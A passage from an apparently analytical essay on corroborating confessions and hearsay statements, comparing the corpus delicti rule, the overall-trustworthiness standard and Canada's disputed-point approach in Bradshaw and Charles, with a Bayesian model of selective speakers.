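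The members of the court-martial judged the parts of the confession separately. The soldier had also admitted a second, more serious act but withdrew that admission in the same interview, and they acquitted him of it. Although the judge had admitted the statement as a whole, the members were still free to evaluate its parts, as the jurors had done in *Opper*.

### State courts that replaced the corpus delicti rule

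State judges usually adopted the overall-trustworthiness standard to replace the corpus delicti rule, and much of their reasoning is about that rule's defects. The Utah Supreme Court gave the fullest version in *State v. Mauchley* (2003). Brent Mauchley claimed that he had fallen down an open manhole in Salt Lake City, and the city's insurer paid him a settlement. Nobody doubted his story. About six months later he walked into a police station and said that he had made it up after noticing the uncovered hole. Filing a claim and receiving a settlement are not crimes, so there was no evidence of fraud apart from the confession, and the corpus delicti rule would have barred a conviction.

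The Utah judges argued that the rule would not have helped even in the case that supposedly gave rise to it. When William Harrison vanished in the seventeenth century, searchers found his hacked and bloody hat. The hat was independent evidence of violence, yet his servant's confession to murder was false. The judges reasoned that checking whether a crime seems to have happened is a poor way to find out whether a confession is true, and that examining the confession would be better. They also saw no rational reason why a criminal careful enough to hide the evidence should escape his own voluntary confession when a careless one does not.

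The judges then described what a trial judge should look for. If there is independent evidence of a crime, the confession is more credible when the speaker shows personal knowledge of it. He may lead the police to evidence they did not have, describe unusual features that have not been made public, or get dull details right, such as which window the burglar forced. They valued dull details because the police are less likely to have suggested them. The man from Mill Road would do fairly well on this test if the police had kept the cut padlock to themselves, and badly if it had been widely known in the neighbourhood.

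For cases like Mauchley's, in which nothing else points to a crime, the judges listed criteria that count in favour of a confession: it was spontaneous, nobody used threats, tricks or promises, the speaker was in good physical and mental condition, and a lawyer was present. The confession must also be consistent with the known facts. This is the weakest part of the opinion. Meeting these criteria makes it less likely that the police forced or tricked someone into confessing, but many of the people who claimed to have kidnapped the Lindbergh baby would have met most of them. Eric Ray, the father in Washington who woke his wife in distress, would have met several too. The Utah judges cited the dismissal of Ray's case as an example of the injustice the old rule can cause. The judges who dismissed it worried that he might have confessed to something he had only imagined, and his spontaneity doesn't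 settle which judges were right.

North Carolina adopted the standard earlier and qualified it more carefully. Jessica Smith, in *State v. Messer, Uncorroborated Confessions & the Corpus Delicti Rule*, traces the change to *State v. Parker* (1985). Parker confessed to killing two men, sinking their bodies in a river and taking $10 from the second man. The police found the bodies weighted with blocks as he had described, but nothing else showed that the second man had been carrying money. The state's highest court upheld the robbery conviction because much of the rest of the confession had proved accurate. It also warned that where there is no independent proof of a loss or injury, the corroboration must be strong and concern essential facts. Facts that are insignificant or unrelated to the crime are not enough.

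*Messer*, the case Smith writes about, is similar, but more depended on the money. Messer told the police that he had shot a man in the head and taken $104 from his wallet. A gunshot wound, a revolver with one spent cartridge and the victim's blood on Messer's jacket supported his account of the shooting. No evidence supported his account of taking the $104, but the prosecution needed a robbery to convict him of felony murder, a killing in the course of another serious crime. The North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, holding that the State need only show that the confession is reliable, not that each incriminating part of it is.

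Both decisions seem reasonable on their facts, mainly because a man who has truthfully admitted shooting someone in the head has little to gain by inventing a theft of $104. The number of confirmed details matters less. He may have got the sum wrong, or supplied a motive because the police asked for one, but the usual reasons for lying about a crime would lead him to deny the theft. If Messer had admitted only the theft, and the confirmed details had been about the dead man's wallet, the inference to the shooting would have been much weaker.

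North Carolina judges have also used the standard in a case where nobody found the dead child's body, according to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. Matthew Hale, the seventeenth-century English judge, wrote that he would never convict anyone of murder or manslaughter without proof of the killing or at least a body.

Colorado's version in *LaRosa* is looser than North Carolina's. Jason LaRosa had told his wife, his mother, his pastor, a police dispatcher and an officer that he had sexually abused his small daughter at a recreation centre. At trial he testified that he had been exhausted and confessed to something that never happened. The prosecution's other evidence showed only that he had visited the centre several times and that it had private family showers. The Colorado Supreme Court abandoned the corpus delicti rule and held that corroboration may come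 from one or more of three sources: facts that support facts in the confession, facts that establish the crime and so support the confession, and the circumstances in which the person confessed.

The last of these sources can in principle be enough by itself. The dispatcher had testified that LaRosa seemed "very lucid", and the officer that his story was coherent. With such testimony, a court could accept a confession without confirming any detail in it. The testimony may show that the speaker was calm and sincere, but so are some of the people who most need protection from their own false confessions. Two dissenting judges, by contrast, thought that existing Colorado law already allowed a jury to convict LaRosa, and they saw the new standard as an unnecessary restriction.

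The South Dakota Supreme Court's *State of South Dakota v. Alvin Plastow* (2015) concerned a better-supported confession. Plastow admitted abusing a three-year-old girl and told a detective that his phone would contain an indecent photograph of her. The police found one that appeared to match. The photograph did not show the crime he had confessed to, so the corpus delicti rule kept his admissions out of evidence, but it did show that he had real knowledge of what he described and was not inventing his interest in the child. The court adopted the trustworthiness standard as an alternative, so prosecutors in South Dakota may satisfy either rule. It listed courts in 17 other states and the District of Columbia that had moved away from the traditional rule or modified it.

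The standard is also stricter in some jurisdictions than in others. In Utah the trial judge must find it more likely than not that the confession is trustworthy before the jury hears it. In Colorado, after the prosecution has presented its case, the judge decides whether the evidence is sufficient. A military judge needs only evidence that tends to establish trustworthiness. All three courts trace their standard to the same sentence in *Opper*, but a confession that meets the military standard might fail Utah's.

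The courts in Utah, Colorado and South Dakota each held that it would be unfair to apply the new standard to a man who had confessed while the old rule was in force, so none of the defendants lost his case under it. Their opinions are therefore better evidence of what judges disliked about the corpus delicti rule than of how well the new standard separates true confessions from false ones. The Idaho Supreme Court (2013), however, upheld a conviction when it overruled its own corpus delicti decisions, in the same month as *LaRosa*.

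### Decisions since 2024

Not every state has moved towards the standard. Minnesota was on South Dakota's list in 2015, but Minnesota's highest court later refused to add a trustworthiness test to the state's statute. When that court restored Nicholas Hill's conviction in 2025, it still required independent evidence of the charged offence. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reports that a dissenting judge in the lower court had found outside support for three of the four elements of the crime. The judge thought Hill's conduct showed his intention, even though Hill never stated it during the attack.

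Washington courts still overturn convictions under the corpus delicti rule, which a judge there called an anachronism in 1996. The law firm Blair Kim Moeller's *What a Confession Cannot Do on Its Own in a Washington Case* (2026) describes an appeals decision of August 25, 2026, that reversed a conviction for delivering drugs because the State had not produced independent evidence of the crime. Defendants in Maine also still rely on the rule, as James Peters did in the Maine Supreme Judicial Court's *State of Maine v. James Peters* (2026).

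Florida applies both approaches, because a statute replaces the corpus delicti rule with a trustworthiness test for listed offences. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) criticised an earlier decision for adding requirements to that test that the legislature had not written. Minnesota's judges also relied on the wording of a statute, but they did so to reject the trustworthiness standard.

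In the civilian federal courts, the standard is still judge-made. Thumma and Brodman (2024) call it a "trustworthiness-and-corroboration" requirement, and the Federal Rules of Evidence contain no equivalent of the military rule. Congress thus told the President to copy a federal practice that had no single authoritative text.

### Trusting the speaker

Outside court, people accept most of what they hear without checking it detail by detail. A doctor believes a patient about when the pain began, and a traveller believes a stranger about which platform the train leaves from. Anyone who insisted on independent evidence for each claim would know very little, and not even his own date of birth. The epistemic argument for the overall-trustworthiness standard is that a reliable speaker's word is itself a reason to believe what he says, including the claims nobody has checked.

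Philosophers disagree about where such a reason comes from. It could come from a general ground, a reason to trust what people say that does not depend on evidence about the particular speaker. Or it could come from a local ground, a reason to trust this speaker on this subject on this occasion.

In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued that we have a general ground for believing what people tell us. He rejected David Hume's view that we trust reports because we have found that they usually match the facts. Coady replied that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of the reports they believe, and that much of our supposed experience of such matches consists of other people's reports. He also argued that if a community's reports had no connection with the facts, outsiders could never work out what its members' words meant, and so would have no grounds for thinking that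 they were making reports at all. If he is right, testimony cannot all be unreliable, and it is reasonable to believe a speaker unless there is a reason not to.

Coady's argument gives only limited support for trusting confessions. Testimony in general could be reliable even if one kind of statement were often false, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave specific reasons in *Smith* for doubting what people say under suspicion. A defender of the overall-trustworthiness standard can accept this and argue that the pressure of an investigation suspends the ordinary presumption in favour of the speaker, but that enough independent corroboration restores it for the whole statement.

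Elizabeth Fricker rejected the general presumption in "Against Gullibility" (1994). She thought that a hearer should look for signs of whether the speaker is trustworthy, meaning both sincere and competent on the subject, and that the hearer can do this without checking the claim itself. A patient who knows that her doctor is honest and well trained has good reason to believe a diagnosis that she could never test. Fricker's account supports the standard more directly than Coady's, because it explains how evidence about a speaker can justify belief in a claim that the evidence does not directly address.

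The main objection to the standard is that evidence of a speaker's reliability about one subject is not automatically evidence of his reliability about another. Competence varies with the subject, so a mechanic may be an excellent authority on gearboxes and a poor one on tax. Sincerity varies too, since many people are truthful about everything except what would shame them or harm someone they love. Confirming a speaker's account of where a van stood may therefore add little support to his account of who started a fire.

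Defenders can answer that the details in a confession are usually more closely connected than gearboxes and tax. They concern one evening and one place, and the speaker claims to have learned them all in the same way. If the man from Mill Road saw the cut padlock on Tuesday night, he was at the shed and was probably well placed to see how the fire began, so his competence about the padlock largely extends to the fire.

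He may not have known what caused the fire. He could have dropped his lighter, seen flames and blamed himself for a fire that the old wiring caused. He may also have lied. Although he had no reason to lie about the padlock, he had a strong reason to lie about who was holding the lighter if his brother was with him that night.

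## The case for corroborating the disputed point

Suppose the man from Mill Road changes his story and says that his brother met him at the yard on Tuesday night and held the lighter. The bus, the fence, the van and the padlock still fit this account, but the brother doesn't dispute those details. He says he was at home. Under the disputed-point standard, the police can't rely on the statement against the brother until they have evidence about where he was or what he did. Traffic camera footage of his car outside the yard would help, even if nobody could confirm the van or the padlock.

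This standard requires less than the majority in *Adams* did, because nobody has to corroborate facts that both sides accept, but more than Chief Judge Baker did, because accurate details about the yard do not count against the brother, however many there are. It suits statements that blame someone else, since a person who took part in a crime can describe it accurately and still lie about who was with him.

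### The video in *Bradshaw*

The Supreme Court of Canada set out the standard most precisely in *R v Bradshaw*, a murder case decided in June 2017. In March 2009 a woman and a man were shot dead five days apart. The police ran a "Mr. Big" operation, in which undercover officers pose as criminals and win a suspect's trust to get him to talk about his crimes. Robichaud Law's *The Supreme Court of Canada has made it clear* (2017) describes what followed. The suspect, Roy Thielen, first confessed to both killings. He then told the officers that Nicholas Bradshaw was responsible for one of them, and he later re-enacted the murders on video. At Bradshaw's trial Thielen refused to testify, so the prosecution asked to show the jury the video.

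In Canada a judge may admit hearsay if it is necessary and meets a threshold of reliability, which means the jury can safely hear the statement even though the defence cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The judge at Bradshaw's trial relied on a good deal of supporting evidence. Forensic findings matched Thielen's description of the murders, and Thielen had correctly described the weather on both nights. Telephone records connected Bradshaw with a victim on the night of one murder and with Thielen on the night of the other. Some evidence suggested that Bradshaw was present when Thielen and another accomplice discussed their plan for one of the killings, and Bradshaw himself had made admissions at a hotel and in a park. The judge admitted the video, and the jury convicted Bradshaw.

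The Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the jury should not have seen it. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, set out four steps for a judge who is asked to rely on corroboration:

1. Identify the material aspects of the statement, meaning the parts that one side wants to use as true.
2. Identify the particular dangers of relying on those parts in this case, such as a motive to lie.
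3. Think of other explanations for the statement, including speculative ones.
4. Decide whether the corroborative evidence, in the circumstances of the case, rules those explanations out and leaves the speaker's truthfulness or accuracy about the material parts as the only likely one.

The material part of the video was Thielen's claim that Bradshaw took part in the murders, and the main danger was that Thielen was shifting blame. He might have committed them without Bradshaw and added him to the story. The forensic findings and the weather fit either account, because Thielen was there in both. The telephone records are better evidence because they concern Bradshaw, but people who know each other have many reasons to call. The majority concluded that the evidence as a whole did not rule out that Thielen had lied about Bradshaw.

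Karakatsanis explained the first step by the purpose of corroboration, which is to substitute for cross-examination, and only on the point that the statement is meant to prove. A lawyer cross-examining Thielen, for example, would not have asked about the weather.

Justices Michael Moldaver and Suzanne Côté dissented. They would have let the judge weigh the corroboration together with everything else that helped the jury assess Thielen. He had incriminated himself in murder, and the jurors could watch him make the statement. The defence could show them that he had told the story differently before, and the judge could warn them about relying on someone like him. The dissenters also gave great weight to Bradshaw's own admissions. This is their best point, because they, unlike the weather, bore directly on whether Bradshaw took part. If the admissions were reliable, the trial judge had evidence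 on the disputed point, and the disagreement was about how much she needed.

### The pistols in *Charles*

Seven years later, in *R. v. Charles* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada considered evidence that confirmed an important part of a statement but not the disputed part. The case arose from a threat in a school washroom. The complainant testified that Yves Charles had pressed a pistol against his hip and, when asked whether it was real, had replied that he thought there was a bullet left in it. Another student, whom the court calls K.A., had been in the room. Police questioned him for about an hour the next day, and he gave a written statement.

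According to York University's *Clarifying Corroborative Evidence and Hearsay*, K.A. wrote that he had been carrying two pellet pistols belonging to a friend, that he handed one to Charles when asked, and that Charles pointed it at the complainant, threatened him and tried to wipe off his fingerprints before giving it back. He also told the police where in his house the pistols were, and they searched the house and found them there. At trial K.A. said he remembered nothing. The judge admitted the statement, reasoning that, given the discovery of the pistols and the circumstances of the interview, the only likely explanation was that it was true.

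The Supreme Court quashed the convictions by four votes to three and ordered a new trial. The prosecution wanted to use the statement to prove what Charles had done, but the search showed only what K.A. kept at home. The pistols would have been in the same place if K.A. had made the threat himself. He also had a reason to lie, since he was facing charges over the incident and claimed only to have carried the weapons. According to Schmitz (2024), in *Split SCC quashes convictions, orders new trial in judgment on hearsay*, Justice Mary Moreau wrote for the majority that evidence with no connection to the point at issue "merely corroborates the declarant's credibility", which she held is not enough.

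The three dissenting judges in *Charles* accepted the steps in *Bradshaw* but argued that the presence of a weapon and its use are logically connected. The prosecution had to prove that there was a pistol, and Charles could have handled it only if it existed, so finding it gave some support to both parts of K.A.'s account. This argument did not go as far as Baker's view in *Adams* that credibility about some facts could carry over to the rest. The judges agreed that finding the pistol could not establish reliability by itself, but thought that it could do so together with the circumstances of the interview. K.A. had consulted a lawyer, his mother was with him, and he had admitted wrongdoing.

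The dissenters were right that the search made it more probable that Charles had held a pistol, but it supported the account that K.A. had held it about as much. The search's likelihood ratio between those two accounts (how probable the evidence is if one is true, divided by how probable it is if the other is) is therefore close to one. The search was nearly worthless against a defendant who said that somebody else had used the pistol, though it would have been valuable against one who said that nobody had brought a pistol to school.

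The prosecution did have better evidence on the disputed point, because the complainant had testified that Charles threatened him. An appeal court had counted the similarity between the complainant's testimony and K.A.'s statement in favour of admitting the statement. All seven Supreme Court judges said it was wrong to do so, because the prosecution had not presented that testimony at the separate hearing on admissibility. *Charles* is therefore a clear ruling about what the pistols could corroborate, but it does not show that K.A. was uncorroborated more broadly.

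### Whether it happened and who did it

The U.S. Supreme Court had drawn the same distinction in *Idaho v. Wright* (1990). A girl of two and a half told a paediatrician that she had been abused, and the medical examination strongly suggested that she was right. The trial court let the doctor repeat what she had said, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether this violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against her. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a five-justice majority, observed that medical signs of abuse "shed no light" on whether a child has correctly identified the abuser. She saw a real danger that jurors would infer from partial corroboration that the whole statement was trustworthy.

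O'Connor went further than this observation required. Wadsworth (1992) explains in *Constitutional Admissibility of Hearsay under the Confrontation Clause* that, under the Court's holding, only the circumstances in which someone made a statement could show it was trustworthy enough to admit. Corroboration could not help, even if it directly implicated the accused. O'Connor thought that a statement's reliability should not depend on the other evidence in the case.

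Justice Anthony Kennedy replied in dissent that most people consider corroboration one of the best ways to tell whether someone is telling the truth. He imagined a child who says that her abuser tied her wrists or has a scar on his abdomen, and physical evidence that confirms it. Marks on the wrists support the claim that someone abused the child but don't show who did it. The scar helps identify him, provided that she had no innocent way of knowing about it. Justice White, whose doubts about the informant in *Spinelli* come close to O'Connor's observation, joined Kennedy's dissent. The two positions are compatible, since one can doubt that confirmed details always support an unconfirmed one and still want judges to consider those that do.

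Physical evidence of a crime can also identify the culprit if only one person could have committed it. In *R v Khan* (1990), the Canadian case that began the modern approach to hearsay, a small girl told her mother that a doctor had sexually assaulted her. She had been alone with him for several minutes shortly before, and forensic tests found semen on her clothing. The stain implicated the doctor because the adults' evidence about who had been in the room made it unlikely that anyone else was responsible. Without such evidence, a stain like that would not usually help much to identify the culprit.

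Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) now takes Kennedy's side on whether judges may look at corroboration. The rule concerns statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would make them only if they were true. If someone offers such a statement in a criminal case because it exposes the speaker to prosecution, it needs "corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness". Most courts had looked for these both in how the speaker came to make the statement and in the other evidence, but some had refused to consider the other evidence. An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2024 tells judges to consider both, including any evidence that undermines the statement. (In *Williamson v. United States*, the Supreme Court had limited the rule to the parts of a statement that are themselves against the speaker's interest.)

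*Wright* and the amended rule differ in more than their treatment of outside evidence. *Wright* interpreted a right that protects defendants against the prosecution's hearsay, and the Court abandoned the constitutional test it applied in 2004. The rule applies to both sides, and defendants often use it to offer another person's confession. If the man from Mill Road had told a friend that he burned down the shed alone, his brother's lawyer would want the jury to hear it. Excluding a true confession could send an innocent man to prison, which is a good reason to let the judge consider everything that supports it.

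The amendment does not say which part of the statement the evidence must support, so it does not adopt the disputed-point standard. The drafting committee's example was evidence placing the person who confessed near the crime. Such evidence bears on the point for which the defence would use the confession, but a judge could comply with the rule by weighing evidence that bears on something else.

### Accomplices

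Long before these cases, judges worried about partial corroboration of accomplices who testified for the prosecution. An accomplice knows how the crime happened and may hope to get a lighter sentence by naming somebody else. In the English case *R v Farler* (1837), Lord Abinger pointed out that a guilty man can always give an accurate account of his own crime. He thought that confirming this account without identifying the others involved was no corroboration at all.

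*R v Baskerville* (1916) turned this into a general definition. Two boys, whom the law then treated as accomplices, testified that Baskerville had committed sexual offences with them. The supporting evidence included a letter he had written to one of them, enclosing money. Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, held that corroboration must be independent evidence "connecting or tending to connect him with the crime". It must confirm in some material respect both that the crime occurred and that the accused committed it. The letter qualified because it linked Baskerville to the boys in a way that fitted their account.

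Lord Reading did not require corroboration of every detail, observing that an accomplice's testimony would then only repeat what other evidence had already proved. Baker made the same objection to *Adams* a century later. Under *Baskerville*, a jury could also convict on an accomplice's word alone if they were convinced, but the judge first had to warn them that doing so was dangerous. Parliament abolished the compulsory warning for accomplices in 1994.

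Canada's Supreme Court rejected the *Baskerville* definition in 1982, in *Vetrovec v The Queen*. The judges reasoned that if the worry about an accomplice is that he may be lying, any evidence that makes him more believable is useful, whether or not it implicates the accused. That reasoning alone would lead back to the overall-trustworthiness standard. In *R v Kehler* (2004), the court added that the supporting evidence must be capable of restoring the jurors' faith in the relevant parts of the witness's account, though it still need not implicate the accused. *R v Khela* (2009), on how judges should instruct juries about such witnesses, made this requirement more concrete. If the only dispute is whether the accused committed the crime, the supporting evidence as a whole must give the jurors confidence that the witness is telling the truth about that.

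The two approaches give different results when evidence supports the accusation indirectly. Suppose the man from Mill Road says that his brother drove him home after the fire and dropped him at a petrol station to buy cigarettes. A receipt shows that he bought them there at 12.40 a.m., when no buses were running. Under *Baskerville* the receipt is useless against the brother, because it doesn't connect him with the yard. It may have some value under *Kehler*, because someone must have driven the man there, and if he has no other friends with cars, the jury has some reason to trust him about who it was. Evidence that he likes that brand of cigarettes would not help under either approach.

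Italy's Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, has long required that a co-accused's statement be confirmed by evidence tied to the individual defendant and to the act alleged against him. Italian lawyers call this *riscontri individualizzanti*. Under article 192(3) of the code of criminal procedure, judges must assess what a co-accused says together with other evidence that confirms its reliability. The article does not mention the person he accuses, so it could be read as requiring only that the statement be trustworthy overall. The court's requirement became important in Mafia trials, in which a former member might accuse dozens of people in one statement. Such a witness may know the organisation thoroughly, and much of what he says about its structure may be easy to confirm, but this does not show that a particular man he names took part in a particular murder.

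Italian courts first assess the witness himself, then whether his account is precise and coherent, and then the external confirmation. The Court of Cassation has said that these stages are not rigidly separate. Courts may believe the witness about one defendant and not about another, as long as the parts they reject are not so closely connected to the rest that they undermine it. They also accept another accomplice's statement as confirmation if the two witnesses reached their accounts independently. The reason for the American military rule against corroborating one confession with another does not apply here, because the second statement comes from a different person.

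### Where to draw the point

The result of this approach depends on how a judge describes the disputed point. In *Charles*, the Supreme Court majority described it as the extent of Charles's involvement. If the question had been whether anyone brought a pistol into the washroom, the search would have strongly corroborated the statement. The trial judge and the majority agreed on what the police had found but disagreed about which question it answered.

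The point can also be too broad even when it concerns the accused. Suppose the police had found Charles's fingerprint on one of the pistols. This would be evidence that he had handled it, but it would fit his account as well as K.A.'s. Charles testified that K.A. had shown him a gun, that he held it for a few seconds and gave it back, and that the friend who owned it was the one who joked about a bullet. Only evidence of what Charles did with the pistol while he held it would support one account over the other.

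The disputed point is therefore best defined as the one on which the competing accounts differ. A judge who carries out the third step in *Bradshaw* properly will identify it, because listing the other explanations for a statement shows which facts they share. If the brother in the timber-yard case says he was at home, footage of his car at the yard bears on the dispute, but if he admits that he drove there to fetch the man and says he never left the car, the footage proves nothing that he denies.

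This makes the standard depend on what the defendant says, and he can change his account when he learns what the prosecution has. A man who at first denied being at the yard may admit it once he has seen the footage, and the police then need other evidence. The admission hurts him, since it puts him at the scene of the crime and contradicts his earlier denial. But the judge often has to rule on a statement before the defendant has testified, and must guess which accounts will matter. That is presumably why the *Bradshaw* test includes explanations that nobody has yet put forward.

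### Ruling out every other explanation

The fourth step is harder to defend than the first. A judge must look for explanations that are "even speculative" and then decide whether the evidence rules them out. Read literally, this comes close to requiring direct proof, because almost any statement that blames someone could be a lie told for reasons nobody has discovered. To rule out every such explanation in the brother's case, a prosecutor would need footage of him setting the fire, which would make the statement unnecessary.

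The wording can be read less strictly. Truthfulness has to be the only *likely* explanation, not the only possible one, and the party offering the statement need only satisfy the judge on a balance of probabilities. In *Charles*, Justice Moreau wrote that the evidence and the circumstances together must rule out "plausible" alternatives. On that reading, a judge should consider far-fetched explanations to avoid missing a realistic one, but can dismiss those that still seem far-fetched. Several pieces of indirect evidence might be enough. The brother's car was outside the yard, he went to hospital that night with a burned hand, and he texted a friend at midnight that the old man's shed was gone. None of this directly proves that he lit the fire, but together it leaves few believable accounts in which he did not.

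How the test works in practice depends on which judges apply it. In *Larue*, a murder case from Yukon, a witness named Asp refused to testify, and the prosecution relied on her out-of-court statements. The Court of Appeal of Yukon held, by two to one, that the statements were reliable enough to admit, because she had no motive to lie, there was DNA evidence, and her account was strikingly similar to what Larue had told undercover officers. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Larue* (2019) upheld the conviction by three to two in a two-paragraph judgment. All five judges said they were applying *Bradshaw*, but Karakatsanis, who had written that decision, was one of the two who would have excluded the statements, and the majority included both judges who had dissented in *Bradshaw*.

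*Larue* suggests that a prosecution can meet the test, at least when it already has the defendant's own words. This raises a new form of Baker's objection about redundancy, because a judge who applies *Bradshaw* strictly may admit a statement on the disputed point only when other evidence has nearly settled that point.

Canadian courts limit the harm this requirement can do by treating corroboration as one of several ways to show that hearsay is reliable. In *R v S.S.*, a girl told a police officer on video that her uncle had abused her, and a psychologist later advised that testifying would traumatise her. The trial judge admitted the video mainly because the officer had followed an established method for interviewing children and, in the judge's view, the girl had no motive to invent the abuse. He also mentioned corroboration of peripheral matters such as the layout of the apartment, but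 she lived there, so her knowledge of the layout does not help show that the abuse happened. The majority in the Court of Appeal for Ontario held that he should not have admitted the video and also rejected his finding about motive. The Supreme Court of Canada restored the conviction in *R. v. S.S* (2023), largely adopting the reasons of the judge who had dissented in Ontario. Under *Bradshaw*, a court may therefore admit a statement with no corroboration of the disputed point if the way it was taken gives enough assurance that it is reliable, but the prosecution cannot make up for a poor interview by corroborating peripheral details.

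The disputed-point standard requires evidence to concern the disputed point and to exclude every other likely explanation. The pistols in *Charles* failed the first requirement. The telephone records in *Bradshaw* met it but were not strong enough to meet the second. The argument for the standard supports the first requirement much better than the second. *Baskerville* shows that a court can impose the first without the second, since the letter only had to connect the accused with the crime.

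The extra strictness in *Bradshaw* is separately justified because nobody could cross-examine Thielen. The boys who accused Baskerville testified in court, where his lawyer could question them about anything the letter left open. When the speaker is absent or claims to remember nothing, the corroboration also has to make up for the missing cross-examination, so it makes sense to require more of it. If the speaker testifies and answers questions, evidence that bears on the disputed point without settling it may be enough.

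## When confirmed details support unconfirmed ones

In *Adams*, Chief Judge Baker thought that a soldier who told the truth about his gun and his victim was probably telling the truth about the robbery too. The majority refused to extend trust from one fact to another. Both positions rest on assumptions about how a speaker's errors are spread across his claims, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps show what those assumptions are. Nobody has measured the relevant probabilities for confessions, so any example must use invented ones, but the pattern matters more than the exact values.

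### Reliable and unreliable speakers

Suppose every speaker is either reliable, and gets each detail right with probability 0.95, or unreliable, and gets each detail right with probability 0.5. Before the police check anything, they think the man from Mill Road is equally likely to be either. The probability that he is right about the lighter is then the average of 0.95 and 0.5, or 0.725.

The police now confirm the bus, the fence, the van and the padlock. A reliable speaker would get all four right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.063. Bayes' rule divides the probability of reaching this result through a reliable speaker by the probability of reaching it at all:

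(0.5 × 0.815) ÷ (0.5 × 0.815 + 0.5 × 0.063) ≈ 0.93

The man is therefore reliable with probability 0.93, which raises the probability that he is right about the lighter to 0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.92. The police have learned nothing new about the lighter, so the whole increase from 0.725 comes from what they have learned about the man. Baker's inference is sound if there are only these two kinds of speaker.

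The same calculation is quicker with likelihood ratios. A reliable speaker is 1.9 times as likely as an unreliable one to get an ordinary detail right (0.95 ÷ 0.5), so each confirmation multiplies the odds that the man is reliable by 1.9. Four confirmations turn even odds into odds of 13 to 1.

The ratio depends on how easily an unreliable speaker could have got the detail right. The police learn almost nothing by confirming that the Walmart in Adams's confession exists, because the ratio is close to one. But if an unreliable speaker had only a one in twenty chance of naming a real local drug dealer, confirming the name "Ootz" would have a ratio of 19, more than four ordinary details provide together.

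Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the details are independent, meaning that once we know what kind of speaker the man is, his being right about one detail doesn't change how likely he is to be right about another. A man who really took the last bus will usually also be right about its route and the time of night, so someone who counts these as three separate confirmations will trust him too much.

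### Speakers who are wrong about the critical detail

The calculation also assumes that a speaker is equally accurate about everything. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot doubted this in 1843. In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (English translation, 2019), he defines a witness's reliability as the share of his past statements that proved true, and points out that even for a witness who is always honest, this share will differ from one kind of case to another.

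So we add selective speakers, who are right about incidental details with probability 0.95 but about the critical detail with probability only 0.2. A selective speaker may be honestly mistaken about the critical detail, or may be lying about it and telling the truth about everything else. Suppose the man from Mill Road is reliable with probability 0.4, unreliable with probability 0.4 and selective with probability 0.2. Before we check any details, the probability that he is right about the lighter is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.62.

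| Incidental details confirmed | Probability that he is right about the lighter, with two kinds of speaker | The same, with selective speakers added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.95 | just under 0.70 |

Four confirmed details now raise the probability only from 0.62 to 0.69, and no number of such details can raise it above 0.70. The four confirmations reduce the share of unreliable speakers from 0.4 to about 0.05. But reliable and selective speakers are equally accurate about incidental details, so confirming those details doesn't help distinguish between them. The man remains twice as likely to be reliable as selective, however many details are confirmed. The limit of 0.70 is the average for a group in which two-thirds of the speakers are reliable and one-third are selective.

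The checks also raise the probability that the man is selective from 0.2 to 0.32, because they make it less likely that he is unreliable and some of that probability shifts to his being selective. His accuracy about the yard gives an officer good reason to think that he knows the yard, but it also makes it more likely that he knows it and is lying about the fire.

Suppose that after confirming the four details, the police also find evidence about who lit the fire, such as a fresh burn on the man's hand. If that evidence is three times as likely if he lit the fire as if he did not, the probability that he lit it rises from 0.69 to 0.87. This fairly weak evidence on the critical point raises the probability more than any number of bus tickets could. That is the best argument for the disputed-point standard, and it doesn't depend on any rule of law.

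The police could also look for reasons to think that the man is not selective. If only 2% of speakers were selective and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, the limit would rise from 0.70 to 0.92, almost as high as with no selective speakers. So anyone who defends the overall-trustworthiness standard in a particular case has to explain why the speaker is unlikely to be right about the surrounding details and wrong about the main point.

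In *Messer*, the North Carolina case, the explanation was that the man had already admitted something much worse than the theft. The man from Mill Road may have a brother to protect, so no such explanation is available for him until the police have looked into that. Baker gave no such explanation in *Adams*. The majority went too far in the other direction by treating the inference from one fact to another as forbidden even where nothing suggests that the speaker is selective.

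### Reliable statements with errors in them

A reliable speaker still makes mistakes. If a statement contains ten independent details and each is true with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. With twenty details, the probability is about 0.36. A long statement will therefore often contain at least one false detail even when the speaker is honest and careful, and a court that required every detail to be true would reject many good witnesses.

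Philosophers call a version of this problem the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. A careful historian believes every sentence in her new book because she has researched each one. She also believes that at least one sentence is false, and says so in the preface, because she knows that nearly all long books contain mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable to hold them.

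One solution is to say that believing something only requires being confident enough of it. Bovens and Hartmann adopt this view in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* and trace it to John Locke. If "confident enough" means a probability of at least 0.9, the historian can believe each sentence without believing that the whole book is free of error, because her confidence in all the sentences together is low.

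"Accepting the whole statement" can therefore mean being ready to rely on any one claim in it, or believing that every claim in it is true, which requires much more. Courts usually mean the former, but a prosecutor often needs several unchecked facts at once. In the model with two kinds of speaker, four confirmations made each unchecked detail 92% likely. If a conviction depends on three unchecked details, the probability that all three are true is only about 0.81, a good deal lower than 0.92. It is higher than the 0.78 we would get by multiplying the three probabilities together, because a speaker who is right about one detail is more likely to be right about the others.

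How much a false detail matters depends on how many true ones accompany it. Reliable speakers get a detail wrong with probability 0.05 and unreliable ones with probability 0.5, so an error divides the odds that the speaker is reliable by ten. It takes four confirmations to offset one error. If police check ten details and find nine right and one wrong, they should still put the probability that the speaker is reliable at 0.97.

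### Evidence that would be the same either way

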